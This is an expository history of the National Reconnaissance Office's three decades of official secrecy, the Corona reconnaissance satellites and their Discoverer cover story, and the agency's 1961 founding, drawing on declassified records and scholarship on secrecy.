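# The Secret Existence of the National Reconnaissance Office and the Corona Satellites, and Whether an AI Organization Could Be Hidden the Same Way

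## What it means for a government agency to be officially secret

The National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) is the United States agency that builds and operates the country's spy satellites. Defense Department and CIA officials set it up in 1961, and the government did not openly admit that it existed for the next thirty-one years. On 18 September 1992, Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Atwood announced that the agency's existence was no longer classified in a one-page notice to reporters, the Department of Defense's *Memorandum for Correspondents* (1992). He acted on the recommendation of the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), the official who then headed the CIA and coordinated all American intelligence agencies.

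The admission was narrow. The Defense Department told reporters that the NRO was one of its agencies, was funded through the National Reconnaissance Program (NRP), and developed, bought and ran "spaceborne and airborne data collection systems". The Secretary of Defense had ultimate responsibility for the office. The DCI set the priorities for what it should look at and, with the Secretary, approved its budget. The notice also named the director, Martin Faga, and his two deputies, and gave a Pentagon address and telephone number. It did not use the word "satellite", give a budget figure or name any project. The department added that it had declassified nothing else about the office.

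By 1961 the CIA and the Air Force each had satellite projects. The NRO's job was to run these as one program, together with spy flights over foreign territory. The Navy's satellites, which picked up signals from foreign radars, joined the program the following spring, according to *Out of the Black* (Richelson, 2008), a history with documents compiled for the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. The NRO has always been something of a hybrid, drawing its staff from the CIA and the armed services and relying on contractors for most of the work.

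Corona was the code name of the first American satellites to bring back photographs from orbit. The CIA's part in it was secret from the start, and the first successful pictures came from a launch on 18 August 1960, a year before the NRO existed. The satellite dropped its exposed film in a capsule, and an aircraft caught the capsule in the air. The NRO's *A Declassified History* credits Corona with searching broad areas at much less risk than a photographic aircraft. Flights continued until May 1972, and the government kept the pictures secret until 1995. Corona was a secret activity that the NRO, itself a secret institution, took over and managed, and the two secrets ended more than two years apart.

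### Levels, compartments and cover

American officials who classify information must assign it to one of three levels, according to the harm its release could do. Under the 1982 executive order on national security information, which still applied when Atwood made his announcement, information was Top Secret if officials could reasonably expect its disclosure to cause "exceptionally grave damage" to national security, and Secret if they could reasonably expect serious damage. Confidential is the lowest level.

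A compartment limits information on a subject to named people whom its managers have briefed, and a high clearance alone does not give anyone else access. From about 1960 onward, officials built up a system of code words that gave protection beyond Top Secret to information about satellites, intercepted signals and other sensitive ways of collecting intelligence. Two of the code words, BYEMAN and TALENT-KEYHOLE, appear beside "Top Secret" in the heading of a memo that Faga wrote on 3 September 1992 about a meeting at which he had argued for admitting that his own agency existed.

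Cover is a false or partial explanation for outsiders who notice a program, a building, a payment or a person's job. A partial explanation can be enough. For example, an NRO employee on loan from the Air Force could truthfully say that he worked for the Air Force. In a memo cited by Richelson, Faga told his staff on the day of the announcement to keep doing this. The agency's existence was now public, but any individual's connection with it remained compartmented information.

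### The "fact of"

Most government secrecy concerns details. The CIA, for instance, has never hidden its own existence, though it hides most of what it does. Officials call the existence of an activity or agency the "fact of" it, and they can classify or release that fact separately from everything else about it.

According to a June 1963 memo, apparently from the CIA's Office of Security, the title "NRO" was Secret, while the existence of the National Reconnaissance Program, the set of projects the office had been created to manage, was Top Secret. On paper, then, a person could be cleared to know the office's name but not to know that it had a program to run. The memo also set out procedures for mentioning the office's leaders and staff in unclassified papers without using either term.

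The government has released information in similarly small pieces. President Carter acknowledged the "fact of" American satellite reconnaissance on 1 October 1978, but the agency responsible for it stayed officially secret until 1992. Before announcing the NRO's existence that year, officials considered admitting that it also ran satellites for intercepting signals, but decided not to.

The government has continued to keep programs officially secret after the public has learned of them. In January 2026, the NRO's *Declassifying JUMPSEAT* (2026) announced that the agency's director, Christopher Scolese, had declassified the existence of JUMPSEAT, a family of signals-collecting satellites that the agency launched between 1971 and 1987 and retired in 2006. Their existence had been in the public domain since the 1980s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NRO Pulls Back the Veil On Cold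 War-Era Intelligence Satellite Program*, so the government declined to acknowledge them for roughly four decades after they became publicly known. Scolese judged that the release would pose little risk to current and future satellites. He called it a "limited declassification", and Scientific American's *U.S. quietly declassifies cold war–era ‘JUMPSEAT’ surveillance satellites* reported that more detail might follow.

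### Public knowledge and official acknowledgement

That gap is possible because, under American rules, information stays classified even after someone discloses it without authority. An official who reads a secret in the newspaper is still not allowed to confirm it. Official acknowledgement requires a separate public statement by the government that the thing exists.

The early satellites suggest one reason to withhold such a statement even from people who already know. Soviet leaders were protesting what they assumed was American spying from space, and the National Security Archive describes a worry in Washington that any acknowledgement would drive them to political and military action against the satellites. The Soviet Union was the main target of the secret and had a fair idea of what was going on, but American silence presumably made it easier for Soviet leaders to limit their response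 to protest.

Two starting dates are given for the NRO, and how long it went unacknowledged depends on which one is used. The first is 25 August 1960, when the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and military policy, discussed a "streamlined management structure" for Samos, the Air Force's own spy satellite project. The council's executive secretary recorded the discussion in a memorandum (Lay (1960), in *Reconnaissance Satellite Program*). Six days later the Secretary of the Air Force created an Office of Missile and Satellite Systems to direct that work. The second is 6 September 1961, when the Defense Department and the CIA agreed on what an NRO brochure calls the first NRO charter.

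The earlier date has some official backing. *Intel Agency's Director Discusses Organization's Post-Declassification Era* (Olay, 2024), a Defense Department news story, dates the department's establishment of the NRO to August 1960. But another of the department's stories, *NRO Maintains Nation's Intel Satellite Edge* (Parrish, 2011), gives September 2011 as the agency's fiftieth anniversary. The NRO itself counts from the later date. Its *More Declassified History* gives 6 September 1961 as its "inception", and it celebrated its sixtieth anniversary on 6 September (NRO, 2021).

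The later date, September 1961, is also better for a history of secrecy, because the 1960 office was not secret. *Aviation Week* reported the Air Force's reorganization at the time, and the Pentagon's unclassified telephone directory for April 1961 listed the Office of Missile and Satellite Systems, with a subheading for satellite reconnaissance. The government began concealing the organization with the September 1961 agreement.

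The first public mention of the NRO came nine years and four months after its founding, in the *New York Times* of 22 January 1971. It was so brief that no other news organization followed it up. In 1973 the NRO became an open secret, meaning that its existence was still classified but people discussed it in public. A congressional report inadvertently revealed its name that year, and on 9 December the *Washington Post* published the first long article about the agency, a little over twelve years after its founding. The government acknowledged the NRO in September 1992, after thirty-one years.

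The three intervals measure different things. The time to first mention shows how long the people inside and their documents went without a visible leak. The time to open secrecy also depends on whether anyone outside notices the leak and thinks it worth pursuing, which nobody did in 1971. The wait for acknowledgement depends largely on what the government chooses to do. In the NRO's case, almost nineteen of the thirty-one years passed between the agency becoming an open secret and the official statement, so the thirty-one-year figure greatly overstates how long the agency was actually unknown.

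The 1992 notice is the better date to use in comparisons because it was the first deliberate and formal disclosure that the NRO existed. The 1973 report was also an official publication, but it disclosed the name by accident. For some years afterwards, the Defense Department's press officers would confirm that the NRO existed if a reporter asked, but would say nothing more. A strict reader could call that acknowledgement. The department did not regard it as declassification, as Richelson notes, and its press officers later went back to refusing even to confirm that the NRO existed.

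### Deep and shallow secrets

The date a secret came out does not show how well it was hidden before then, or from whom. *Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010), an article in the *Stanford Law Review*, offers a way to describe both without having to judge what the secret contains.

In 1988, the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele distinguished between shallow and deep secrets in dealings between private parties. If an employee knows that her boss held a closed meeting about her performance but does not know what anyone said, the content of the meeting is a shallow secret. If she has no idea that there was a meeting, it is a deep secret. Someone who knows a secret exists can decide whether to look into it or demand an explanation, but the target of a deep secret cannot do either. The political scientists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson later applied the idea to states, with citizens in the employee's place.

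Pozen thinks the simple version breaks down because a government is many groups of people who know different things, and so is the public. The same secret can therefore be deep for some of them and shallow for others. Its depth also depends on how broadly one describes it. He therefore treats depth as a continuum and places a secret on it by asking how many people know that it exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. At the deep end, a small group of similar officials hides something's existence from the public and from other officials, who then cannot check or influence what the group does. At the shallow end, ordinary citizens understand that the government is withholding something and can roughly estimate what. Cover stories make a secret deeper, and so does illegality, because people assume that officials obey the law.

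Depth in this sense is separate from the level of classification, which ranks the harm that disclosure might do. The NRO's name remained classified from the 1960s until 1992, but the secret became far shallower in the early 1970s, when newspaper readers could learn that the agency existed. Pozen classes open secrets as extremely shallow. The government knows that the public knows, but refuses to confirm it. The American system also has a formal category for secrets near the deep end of the scale, the unacknowledged special access program, or "black" program, whose existence and purpose are both classified.

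Each additional person who knows a secret might reveal it, and also adds to the messages and papers from which outsiders can infer it. By this test, the NRO was unlikely to stay secret for long. A commission reported in 1996 that contractors supplied tens of thousands of its workers, though this figure doesn't show how many contractor employees in earlier decades knew the name of the agency they were ultimately working for.

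To show why it matters what sort of people know a secret, Pozen imagines a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister. If only the agency's leaders and a few White House officials know of it, everyone who knows has similar training and is used to concealing things. If a handful of Justice Department lawyers also know, the secret is less secure, because their main duty is to enforce the law and they may try to stop the plot or take their objections elsewhere. The NRO's founders came from several organizations with competing interests, but nearly all of them belonged to the defense and intelligence world. The slip that made the agency an open secret came from Congress, outside that circle. One accident proves little, but it is the kind we would expect from Pozen's test.

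How much outsiders know depends partly on what they have reason to expect. Pozen gives the example of the atomic bomb. Americans in the Second World War could assume that their government was developing new weapons, and to that extent the project was a shallow secret. It was also a deep secret, because hardly anyone outside could have guessed that the weapon would be nuclear. The NRO's secrecy was likewise partly shallow and partly deep. The Air Force had discussed Samos openly until 1961, so an attentive reader had good reason to suppose that the United States was trying to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit. But nothing in the public record would have led that reader to suspect that a single office controlled the satellites of both the Air Force and the CIA.

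Pozen judges timing by whether outsiders learn of a secret while they can still influence the policy or only after it has been carried out. He would call the assassination plot a deep secret even if the whole country heard of it the morning after. By that standard, the NRO's early years still count as a deep secret, no matter how much has come out since. Corona had already been out of service for eighteen months when the *Washington Post* published its article in December 1973.

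## Corona and its public name, Discoverer, 1958–1972

Officials could hide the NRO by keeping its name out of papers and telephone directories, but they could not hide its satellites that way. People can hear a rocket launch from miles away, and foreign governments can pick up a satellite's radio signals and track it by radar. Kenneth Greer described these problems in a classified 1973 history of Corona, which the CIA (1995) published in a volume of documents. The government's solution, from 1959 to early 1962, was to announce the launches as part of Discoverer, an Air Force research series, and hide the satellites' real purpose.

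### The canceled satellite

Corona began as part of WS-117L, a 1950s Air Force plan for a family of reconnaissance satellites. By late 1957, WS-117L was behind schedule and far too well known. Reporters had worked out that it involved military reconnaissance satellites, and one of their names for it was "Spy in the Sky".

This publicity worried officials because foreign governments were hostile to any overflights. The CIA had been flying the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, over the Soviet Union since 1956. *The National Reconnaissance Office at 50 Years* (Berkowitz, 2011) reports that Eisenhower had insisted on running those flights as a classified operation because he considered it an act of war for uniformed military personnel to fly over Russia.

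In February 1958, Eisenhower endorsed a faster and more secret alternative, in which a joint CIA and Air Force team would take over the part of WS-117L most likely to produce photographs soon. Richard Bissell, who had run the U-2 project for the CIA, led the team with Brigadier General Osmond Ritland of the Air Force.

The team first had to make it look as if the satellite had been abandoned. The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the Pentagon's new office for space projects, ordered the Air Force to drop its plan for an interim reconnaissance satellite launched by a Thor rocket. Suppliers received formal contract cancellations and were genuinely angry. Corona's managers then cleared very few people in the Air Force and the companies, and told them how to restart the canceled work.

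The managers also left few papers. The CIA's Corona files contain nothing for a period beginning on 5 December 1957, although officials made major decisions in those months. The only original record of the President's approval of the project in April 1958 was reportedly a note the CIA's deputy director wrote on the back of an envelope.

Purchasing was likewise split into a visible part and a hidden part. ARPA was to pay for the rockets and upper stages through the Air Force, while the CIA bought the pods that held the camera and film. For the U-2, the CIA had used its authority to spend "unvouchered funds", money exempt from the usual accounting, and Bissell's instructions were to follow the U-2 pattern. Lockheed, the prime contractor, already held the main WS-117L contract, which presumably made its work on a satellite easier to explain. General Electric made the return capsule, and Itek,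 a new company with roots at Boston University, designed the camera. Itek's design had displaced one by Fairchild, so the managers had Fairchild build Itek's camera as compensation.

### How a mission worked

Crews launched Corona from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, sending it south over the Pacific so that debris from a failed launch would not fall on towns. The southward path put the satellite into an orbit that passed close to both poles while the earth turned beneath it. The Thor rocket burned almost all its fuel and dropped away, and the Agena, an upper stage with its own engine, carried the camera into orbit. If the Agena's angle was off by little more than one degree at that point, it could come down before completing one orbit.

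The first missions lasted about a day. The satellite orbited the earth 17 times and crossed Soviet or other closed territory on seven of those orbits. Crews had to launch in the early afternoon so that there would be daylight over the targets and at the recovery. They also had to wait for gaps between trains, because a busy railroad line ran through the base.

The camera's lens swept from side to side across the satellite's path, exposing a long strip of film each time. The ground passed below at about five miles a second, so a mechanism had to compensate for the motion to keep the picture from smearing. An average image covered an area of about 10 by 120 miles, according to the NRO's fact sheet *Corona Facts*. The exposed film wound onto a spool inside the return capsule. WS-117L's designers had planned to transmit pictures to the ground by radio, but Corona's managers expected better detail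 from returned film.

To return the film to Earth, the Agena tipped downward by 60 degrees and released the capsule. Small rockets spun the capsule to keep it steady, a larger one slowed it so that it fell out of orbit, and others stopped the spin. The capsule then shed its rocket and heat shield and opened its parachutes. Releasing the capsule one second early or late could shift the landing point by about five miles.

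Near Hawaii, an Air Force plane flew across the top of the parachute and caught it with a hook hung below the aircraft like a trapeze. The crew winched the capsule aboard. In early practice with one type of parachute, crews recovered only 49 of 74 test capsules, mainly because the parachutes fell too fast for several attempts. Engineers produced a slower parachute before the first satellite was ready.

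If the planes missed, a ship could send a helicopter to pick the capsule out of the water. To keep anyone else from recovering it, the designers gave the capsule a plug of compressed salt. The plug was meant to dissolve after one to three days, letting in water and sinking the film.

The film was then developed and sent to the CIA's photographic interpreters, with copies going to the military intelligence agencies and the Strategic Air Command. On 26 August 1960, Eisenhower issued an order governing who could see the pictures or learn from them that the satellite existed. He made department heads personally responsible for choosing readers on a "must know" basis and had them send the names to the Director of Central Intelligence. Each reader was to be told that the President himself forbade mentioning the subject to anyone not on the list.

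A plan from the same day gave the Air Force 479 places on the list, the Navy 100 and the CIA's photographic staff 164, a total of 743 before counting anyone else. In September, the committee in charge asked for more. The acting chairman of the board above it told members to remove people who were listed because of their position and didn't need the material, and the revised request was smaller. Even so, hundreds of people knew about the satellite within weeks of its first success, nearly all of them in defense and intelligence.

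### The Discoverer story

Corona's managers first intended to describe the launches as experiments within WS-117L. By August 1958 that story had become dangerous, because so many people had identified WS-117L as a reconnaissance program. The managers feared that their own government might cancel Corona if anyone identified it as one too.

Corona's planners needed a story that would separate it from WS-117L and explain why the Air Force kept launching stabilized vehicles into low orbits and bringing things back from them. They divided the program into two supposedly unrelated series: Sentry, later renamed Samos, would be the Air Force's reconnaissance project, and Discoverer would be for research. A press release of 3 December 1958 told the public that the first Discoverer launches would test the vehicle itself and that later ones would explore conditions in space. The Air Force would send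 up live animals and other specimens and try to recover them, which gave the capsule a plausible reason to return to earth.

This cover story required real equipment and real flights. The managers planned five vehicles to carry animals, including two spares, and had to ask the President for more money, partly because ARPA would not pay for launches that only supported the cover story. Engineers designed a life-support system for a primate, according to a collection of program veterans' accounts published by the NRO.

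The only animals to fly were four black mice on Discoverer III, launched on 3 June 1959. They replaced an earlier group that had died before launch after eating the coating sprayed on their cages. The Agena drove the replacements into the Pacific. A British animal-welfare society protested to the American ambassador, and newspapers compared the flight unfavorably with the Soviet launch of the dog Laika. The cover had brought Corona bad publicity, but none of it concerned spying.

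The managers continued to supply evidence that Discoverer was a research program. Discoverers XIX and XXI carried instruments to gather data for a planned early-warning satellite, and a camera flight at the end of 1961 also released a small radio satellite for amateurs to track. A 1960 message, since released by the NRO, set out in advance the public explanation for a series of flights. The Air Force was to describe Discoverer XVI as a test of an improved Agena engine during two days in orbit. The Air Force was introducing a more powerful Agena that autumn, but the flight also carried a new camera model.

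At Vandenberg, workers without clearance could not be allowed to see the payload, whose doors could reveal the camera behind them. Technicians tried using paper, piano wire and ping-pong balls to make a cover for the doors that the rush of air would strip off after launch. They tested it on the side of a sports car on a freeway late one evening, until the highway patrol caught up with them. The cover worked on the car but failed on the next rocket.

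Officials kept Corona secret by giving a false purpose for flights that anyone could observe. Outsiders could check the launch, the orbit and the recovery, so officials had good reason to describe those accurately. They had to hide little beyond the capsule's contents, which nobody outside the program could inspect because the Air Force caught the capsule with its own plane and flew it away.

The cover story also misled people inside the government. In June 1961, *The Airman*, a magazine for Air Force personnel, described the Discoverer program without mentioning photography. Years later, a memo released by the NRO corrected a claim that a capsule had carried scientific data on propulsion and communications, and gave the old cover story as the probable source of the mistake.

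### From the first failures to the first photographs

The first launch attempt ended on the pad in January 1959, when the explosive bolts joining the Thor and the Agena went off during a test. That vehicle never received a Discoverer number, and histories usually count from Discoverer I, launched on 28 February 1959. It carried no camera. No radio signals came back. The project's engineers first believed that it had reached orbit, but most people later concluded that it had come down near the South Pole.

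By the end of June 1960, Corona had made twelve launches and recovered no capsules. Of the eight satellites that carried cameras, four did not reach orbit, three had camera or film failures, and one lost its capsule. Bissell called the work "a most heartbreaking business", because the engineers never got the hardware back and had to infer each fault from radio signals. On one flight the capsule's rocket pushed it into a higher orbit.

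Corona's acetate film tore in the vacuum of space and jammed the camera, so Eastman Kodak switched to polyester. Technicians cut surplus metal off the vehicle, reportedly with tin snips, to help it reach orbit. The rockets that spun the capsule tended to explode, so engineers replaced them with cold-gas jets.

Discoverer XIII combined these changes in August 1960 on a diagnostic flight with no camera or film. The capsule landed about 330 miles northwest of Hawaii, well outside the planned area, and a ship's crew pulled it from the ocean. It was the first object anyone had recovered from orbit, nine days before the Soviet Union recovered two dogs.

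*Corona Facts* dates this recovery to 12 August, but an NRO-released account by the Air Force unit that carried it out gives 11 August. The earlier date fits better with the *New York Times*, which reported on the 12th that the capsule had returned safely.

On 15 August, the Air Force chief of staff, General Thomas White, presented the capsule to Eisenhower at the White House. *First American flag launched and returned from orbit 60 years ago* (2020) recounts that White told the President it held "a great many telemetering equipments and other scientific instruments", and then pulled an American flag from inside. The capsule later went on public display at the Smithsonian Institution.

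Officials had expected the first recovered capsule to contain film and had planned to swap it secretly for another capsule on the way to Washington. Discoverer XIII carried no film, so they didn't need to make the swap. White's description of the capsule was accurate, and the ceremony made the cover story for the rest of the series more believable.

Discoverer XIV took off three days later, on 18 August, carrying a camera and film. The Agena nearly tumbled during its first few orbits and used up much of its control gas, but it steadied in time to release the capsule. On 19 August, Captain Harold Mitchell's crew caught its parachute on their third pass. Mitchell had missed the previous capsule, and the Air Force had posted him far from the expected landing point. But the capsule overshot, and three planes nearer the target were chasing the wrong radar signal.

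The press release gave the tilt and period of the satellite's orbit, the weight of the capsule and the altitude at which Mitchell caught it, but did not mention the photographs. Six days after the recovery, Edwin Land, the head of Polaroid and one of Eisenhower's scientific advisers, unrolled a spool of the film across the floor of the Oval Office.

The film covered about a million square miles of the Soviet Union and eastern Europe. It showed more of the Soviet Union than all the U-2 flights combined. Berkowitz counts 24 successful U-2 missions between July 1956 and 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot down Francis Gary Powers. Interpreters identified 64 Soviet airfields and 26 new anti-aircraft missile sites. The U-2's pictures were much sharper, but the satellite photographed places the plane had never reached and put no pilot at risk.

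### Twelve years of flights

The program was slow to become reliable. The capsule from Discoverer XV sank before a ship could reach it. Discoverer XVII's capsule came back safely, but the film had broken almost as soon as the camera started. By early August 1961, Corona had flown 17 cameras and returned usable photographs from only four. Those four had covered about 13 million square miles, nearly half the area of interest.

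Results improved after Corona satellites began carrying a pair of cameras in February 1962. One looked slightly forward and the other slightly back, which gave interpreters a three-dimensional view. The two-camera model flew 26 times by the end of 1963, and crews recovered the film from 20 of those flights. From August 1963, satellites carried two capsules, so one could return while the other stayed in orbit. By 1970, a mission could last 19 days.

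The pictures also became more detailed. *Corona Facts* says the smallest objects they could show were 25 feet across at first and 6 feet by the end, but the CIA's 1995 volume gives 40 feet for the first camera. The last satellite was launched on 25 May 1972, and its final film came back on 31 May. The program took more than 800,000 images, according to the CIA's *CORONA* (2015).

Totals for launches and successes vary with what is counted. Greer and *Corona Facts* both number the final launch as the 145th, which is the best figure for the whole program. A table in the CIA volume adds up to 121 because it counts the main Corona camera units. Adding the seven Discoverers that carried no camera and the 15 flights of two related systems brings that total to 143, close to 145. Greer also counts 165 recoveries, more than the number of launches, because later satellites carried two capsules each.

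The two related systems were Argon and Lanyard. Argon was a mapping camera that the Army sponsored and Eisenhower allowed into the Corona project. It flew 12 times between 1961 and 1964, with seven successes by the NRO's count. Lanyard was a stopgap meant to take sharper pictures until a better system was ready. It flew three times in 1963, but only one flight succeeded, and its pictures were poorly focused.

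### The end of the Discoverer name

The Discoverer name lasted until 13 January 1962, when the 37th satellite in the series failed to reach orbit. In Greer's judgment, the cover story "had simply worn out". The managers expected as many as 18 to 24 launches a year, perhaps for years. That many launches would have been hard to pass off as an experimental program, especially one that had flown animals only once. After that, Corona flew without a public name, as the government stopped explaining what its military satellites were for.

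Some outsiders had come close to the truth while the cover story was still in use. On 12 August 1960, the *New York Times* called the recovery of Discoverer XIII an important step toward satellites "that will be able to spy from space" and predicted that the same technique would eventually bring back photographs. Discoverer had already carried cameras eight times, and the first film came back a week after the article. The newspaper recognized that the technology could be used for spying, but gave no sign of knowing that the Air Force was already using it for that purpose.

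The secret survived an even clearer clue in 1964. A Corona satellite launched that April did not respond to repeated commands to release its film, and one of its capsules fell on a mountain farm in Venezuela. Two farm workers found it in July. Their employer tried to sell it, then pried off parts to use as household utensils and toys. A local photographer telephoned the American embassy, and a Venezuelan newspaper printed three pictures of the capsule with a charred roll of film visible inside. Corona officers flew in, posing as ordinary Air Force representatives, bought the capsule from the Venezuelan government and dismissed it as a NASA experiment that had gone wrong. The *New York Times* gave the story about a dozen lines.

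## How the National Reconnaissance Office was set up and hidden, 1960–1963

By the time Corona lost its public name in January 1962, American officials had spent a year trying to hide Samos, the Air Force's own reconnaissance satellite project. The Air Force had openly admitted what Samos was for, and a formerly classified account released by the NRO calls it the "overt" project. Officials created the NRO while they were making Samos secret.

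### Samos in the open

Samos was what remained of WS-117L after Corona was split off. The Air Force planned some versions that would scan their film in orbit and radio the pictures down, others that would return the film in a capsule, and some that would pick up Soviet and Chinese radar signals. Richelson (2012), in *Lifting the Veil on NRO Satellite Systems and Ground Stations*, points out that open congressional hearings in the late 1950s had already shown that the United States was developing a photographic satellite.

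Officials had argued since 1957 about whether to acknowledge a reconnaissance satellite project. According to *Management of the National Reconnaissance Program 1960-1965*, a classified history Perry wrote as the NRO's historian, those who wanted a secret satellite included General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's missile program, Richard Bissell of the CIA, and James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser. They feared that Eisenhower would forbid an open one because of his policy of keeping space for peaceful purposes. Most senior officers of the Strategic Air Command, which expected to use the satellite, wanted the government to acknowledge it openly. Perry notes that those who favored secrecy were also the most confident that the satellites would work.

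Corona gave the first camp its secret satellite. Samos continued openly, and from January 1960 Schriever and the Air Force chief of staff, General Thomas White, spoke publicly about the program and its goals.

Eisenhower accepted this and ordered that Samos remain unclassified in outline, although its operations and pictures would be secret, according to Richelson. On 28 September 1960 he discussed the next generation of satellites with George Kistiakowsky, Killian's successor as science adviser. Eisenhower conceded that outsiders would expect the United States to try for sharper pictures than Samos could take, but he wanted the work on sharper cameras kept "black", or wholly unacknowledged, according to *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976* (Richelson, 2007). The first such project, later named Gambit, began that month.

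By then Samos was over budget, and most of its own program officers thought the radio method would not work. On 25 August 1960, the National Security Council moved the project from the Air Force's ordinary chain of command to the Secretary of the Air Force. In practice, the Under Secretary, Joseph Charyk, would run it and report directly to the Secretary of Defense.

Dudley Sharp, the Secretary of the Air Force, set up the new Office of Missile and Satellite Systems when he signed the two orders on 31 August 1960. Richelson (2000) correctly names Sharp, but Richelson's 2008 history names Eugene Zuckert, who did not take office until 1961, under President Kennedy.

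Killian and Edwin Land had wanted a more secret arrangement. Just before the council met on 25 August, they proposed to Eisenhower a new national office to design, buy and operate reconnaissance satellites. Berkowitz reports that they thought it should be civilian and classified, because the Soviet Union might see an openly military spacecraft flying over its territory as a provocation. Eisenhower agreed and said he regretted not doing so two years earlier, when he approved Corona.

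The office that Sharp created six days later had a civilian head but was not classified. Berkowitz says officials later hid Charyk's office inside the Air Force's Space Systems Division. They can't have finished before April 1961, when the Pentagon's unclassified directory still listed both the office and the director of the Samos project.

### The end of the announcements

By the autumn of 1960, some officials were uneasy about the open policy. On 24 October, those at a meeting in Charyk's office discussed how to handle the film that Samos would return. One suggestion was to deceive the American public and the Soviet Union by announcing that successful flights had failed. Two days later, an Air Force security official reported that a congressman, Bill Miller, had given the Secretary of Defense a paper on Samos containing classified information. Miller had apparently got it from a contractor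 and the Air Force.

Some State Department officials instead proposed a policy of "responsible openness" for Samos, with the program run by a civilian body outside both the Defense Department and the CIA. They argued that satellites would steadily reduce the value of secrecy, first for the Soviet Union and then for the United States. They also thought that if Washington was open about its satellites, other countries might come to accept them as a peaceful use of space.

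The main objection to disclosure, according to Perry, was that the government would find it very hard to hide the satellites again. This argument favored secrecy whenever officials were in doubt, since they could always disclose later. Samos was a partial exception, because the government had already described it in public and was about to try to conceal it.

Kennedy took office on 20 January 1961. Six days later Arthur Sylvester, the Pentagon's head of public affairs, sent him a memo about the coming launch of Samos II. It described a "severe reduction" in what the press would be told. From February, officials needed a special clearance to see information about Samos. Charyk's office had to approve any public statement about satellite reconnaissance, and managers discouraged people from using the word "Samos" even in classified papers. They wanted outsiders to think the project was still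 only research, while they tried to get it into regular service as soon as possible.

Charyk was also looking for a way to hide Gambit, and this led to a broader plan. The military would say equally little about all its satellites, so that an observer could not pick out the ones that took photographs. The plan went through the code names CENTURY, RAINCOAT and UMBRELLA before it became official policy on 23 March 1962, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Roswell Gilpatric issued Directive S-5200.13, *Security and Public Information Policy for Military Space Programs*.

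The directive classified details of every American military space program as Secret or higher, on the reasoning that protecting some programs while continuing "an open launch policy for others" would draw attention to the sensitive ones.

This blackout was easier to keep up than the Discoverer story because officials no longer had to invent a purpose for each flight and supply evidence for it. But people working on other military satellites now had to keep details of their projects secret so that the reconnaissance satellites would not stand out.

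### The founding letter

Charyk controlled Samos but did not have full control of Corona, the Army's Argon or the Navy's satellite. In the spring of 1961, he brought up the limits of his authority with Robert McNamara, Kennedy's Secretary of Defense.

Historians differ about what persuaded McNamara to create a single office. Richelson points to Killian and Land, who kept pressing for closer cooperation, and to at least one dispute between the CIA and the Air Force over a launch planned for 1961. Perry places the problem inside the Defense Department and says that Charyk and Bissell were working together in complete harmony. The Army wanted to run its own new mapping satellite and have a committee of the three services coordinate the work. Charyk's side feared that this would expose reconnaissance secrets to many people who should not manage such programs but would be tempted to try.

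Both accounts may be true, since the two men could have got on well while their agencies argued. Perry worked from the NRO's files and did not have access to the CIA's internal correspondence, so he may have missed some of the CIA's complaints.

On 24 July 1961, Charyk sent McNamara two draft agreements. The first would create a covert National Reconnaissance Office, with Bissell as director and Charyk as his deputy. Cyrus Vance, the Defense Department's general counsel, suggested the second, which would put everything under a special assistant in the Defense Department whose appointment would be secret.

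The drafts came with a list of pros and cons that favored the first, which proposed a joint office. One advantage of a joint office was that neither agency would have to change visibly, but the arrangement would work only if the two men in charge trusted each other. The main objection to the second draft was that the Defense Department would have to run large covert operations when its normal methods were "completely foreign to this task".

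McNamara signed a version of the first draft on 7 August, but it was later replaced. According to Perry, many in the new administration blamed the CIA, and Bissell in particular, for the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in April, and either McNamara or some White House advisers objected to making Bissell director. Allen Dulles, the Director of Central Intelligence, also asked for changes and preferred a letter to a formal agreement between the agencies. The final version made Charyk and Bissell joint heads.

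The NRO's founding document is a four-page Top Secret letter from Gilpatric to Dulles, dated 6 September 1961. Dulles's deputy, General Charles Cabell, agreed to it for the CIA. The letter created the NRO and its program, called for a single security system to protect all the projects, and gave Charyk full authority over reconnaissance within the Defense Department.

The letter left the division of work between the two agencies almost entirely open, saying only that the directors should make the best use of each agency's talents. The agreement also promised a new public information policy to make satellite launches less vulnerable to international protest. The directive of March 1962 supplied that policy.

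The joint leadership lasted only a few months. The 5412 Group, a committee that advised the President on whether to fly reconnaissance missions, refused to ratify the agreement because it wanted one person in charge. Dulles left the CIA in November 1961 and Bissell early the next year. After months of exchanging drafts, the Defense Department and the CIA agreed on 2 May 1962 to have a single director, and Charyk took the post. The same agreement left the CIA in charge of the projects it already managed.

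Secrecy misled even officials who knew about the NRO. The Defense Department's directives creating the office and naming Charyk as its head generally gave no hint that the CIA was involved. Perry says many people in the department therefore assumed the office was far more independent and powerful than it was.

### The fear of a Soviet response

The United States hid the satellites mainly because Kennedy and his advisers worried that, if it acknowledged them, Soviet leaders would feel compelled to treat them as they had treated Powers's U-2. Soviet leaders could ignore a secret satellite without losing face, but they might have to respond if the United States openly claimed to be photographing their bases.

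An American intelligence estimate of August 1960, on what the Soviets could do to interfere with the satellites, had similarly concluded that acknowledging the program would force them to react. This was a prediction, written before Corona had returned any photographs. Some well-informed people disagreed. In April 1959 Richard Leghorn, the head of the camera company Itek, had argued that secrecy made the satellites look like espionage, which he thought was the "worst possible" way to present them. He recommended a political campaign to make them acceptable.

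The U-2 gives the argument only limited support. The Soviets shot the plane down before the US government had acknowledged the flights, so secrecy did not protect it once they had a missile that could reach it. The case does show that being caught can be politically damaging, because Eisenhower had to stop flights over the Soviet Union.

At the Paris summit in May 1960, however, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev told Eisenhower in an angry exchange about the U-2 that he was concerned only with airplanes. According to Eisenhower's memoirs, which Perry quotes, Khrushchev said that any nation that wanted to photograph Soviet territory from satellites was "completely free to do so". Perry took this as a sign that the Soviets would tolerate satellites without the concessions to openness that the State Department favored. But officials could reasonably have hesitated to rely on a remark made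 in a quarrel, especially since no satellite had yet photographed the Soviet Union when he made it.

The Soviet Union protested about American space espionage but never shot down an American satellite. This fits the official argument, since Washington stayed silent, but we would also expect it if Khrushchev had meant what he said. The months when the Air Force openly discussed Samos do not show which explanation is right, because satellites were much harder to hit than aircraft. President Carter acknowledged satellite reconnaissance in 1978 and no attack followed, but by then the two countries were relying on satellites to check arms control agreements.

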